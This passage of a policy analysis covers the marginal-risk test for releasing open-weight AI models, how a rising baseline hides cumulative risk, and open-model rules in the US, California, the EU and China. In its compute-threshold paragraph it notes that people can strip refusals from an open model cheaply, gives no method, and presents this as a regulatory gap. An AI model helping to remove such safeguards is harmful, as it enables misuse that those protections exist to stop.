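Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a different test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, based on marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. An assessor names a particular threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk. The assessor also considers how easily defenders could adapt and states what remains uncertain. The researchers applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, including biological misuse, and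 found that most had left out some of these steps.

The test prevents the common mistake of treating a frightening answer from an open model as strong evidence of added risk. If the same answer is in any university library, banning the model would give up a lot without preventing anything. DNA screening also matters to the release decision under this test, because the same model adds less risk when screening is good.

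The result of such a comparison depends on the baseline, however. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against the open models that already existed and found that it added little. The next developer could compare its model with gpt-oss and find the same. If each of ten releases increases the number of people able to do serious harm by 10%, each looks minor, but together they multiply that number by about 2.6. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers similarly excuses a company from protecting a model's weights against theft if somebody has already published a better model. This is sensible for a single model, but it would let the baseline keep rising.

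Also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI, would show the total added risk, but it would not settle what to do about it. Once a model at the new level is public, withholding another prevents little, however large the total. The test therefore matters most for the developer about to be first and gives weak guidance to those who follow. In biology, the evidence the test requires hardly exists, so people who want proof before restricting anything and people who want proof before releasing anything can both cite the same small trials.

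### What developers have to do now

No US federal law stops a company from publishing the weights of a powerful model. According to Toh and Jain, a federal agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions and recommended watching for changes in it. The government now reviews some closed models before release under a new voluntary framework, which, according to The Next Web, doesn't cover open models.

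California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, well above Z.ai's $105 million in 2025. The law requires a company to explain its precautions but does not forbid it from releasing a model.

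The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model, whether or not it publishes the weights. The European Commission, which has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, says they apply to only a small number of providers. Its code of practice singles out four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, as *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) notes.

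A threshold based on training compute misses some misuse risks. Gomes observes that models small enough to run at home may fall below it. People who alter a model take on a developer's legal duties only if they change it substantially, and removing refusals takes almost no compute. A person can therefore make a legally compliant model dangerous without taking on those duties.

China's main rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public inside the country, so a company that only publishes weights is largely outside them. Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, according to the scholar Graham Webster, cited in The Next Web. Voluntary work on catastrophic misuse is growing. Tse and colleagues cite the second version of a risk framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. Z.ai published no safety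 framework for GLM-5.2. It later delayed GLM-5.3 but was not legally required to, so a competitor would be free to skip such a delay.
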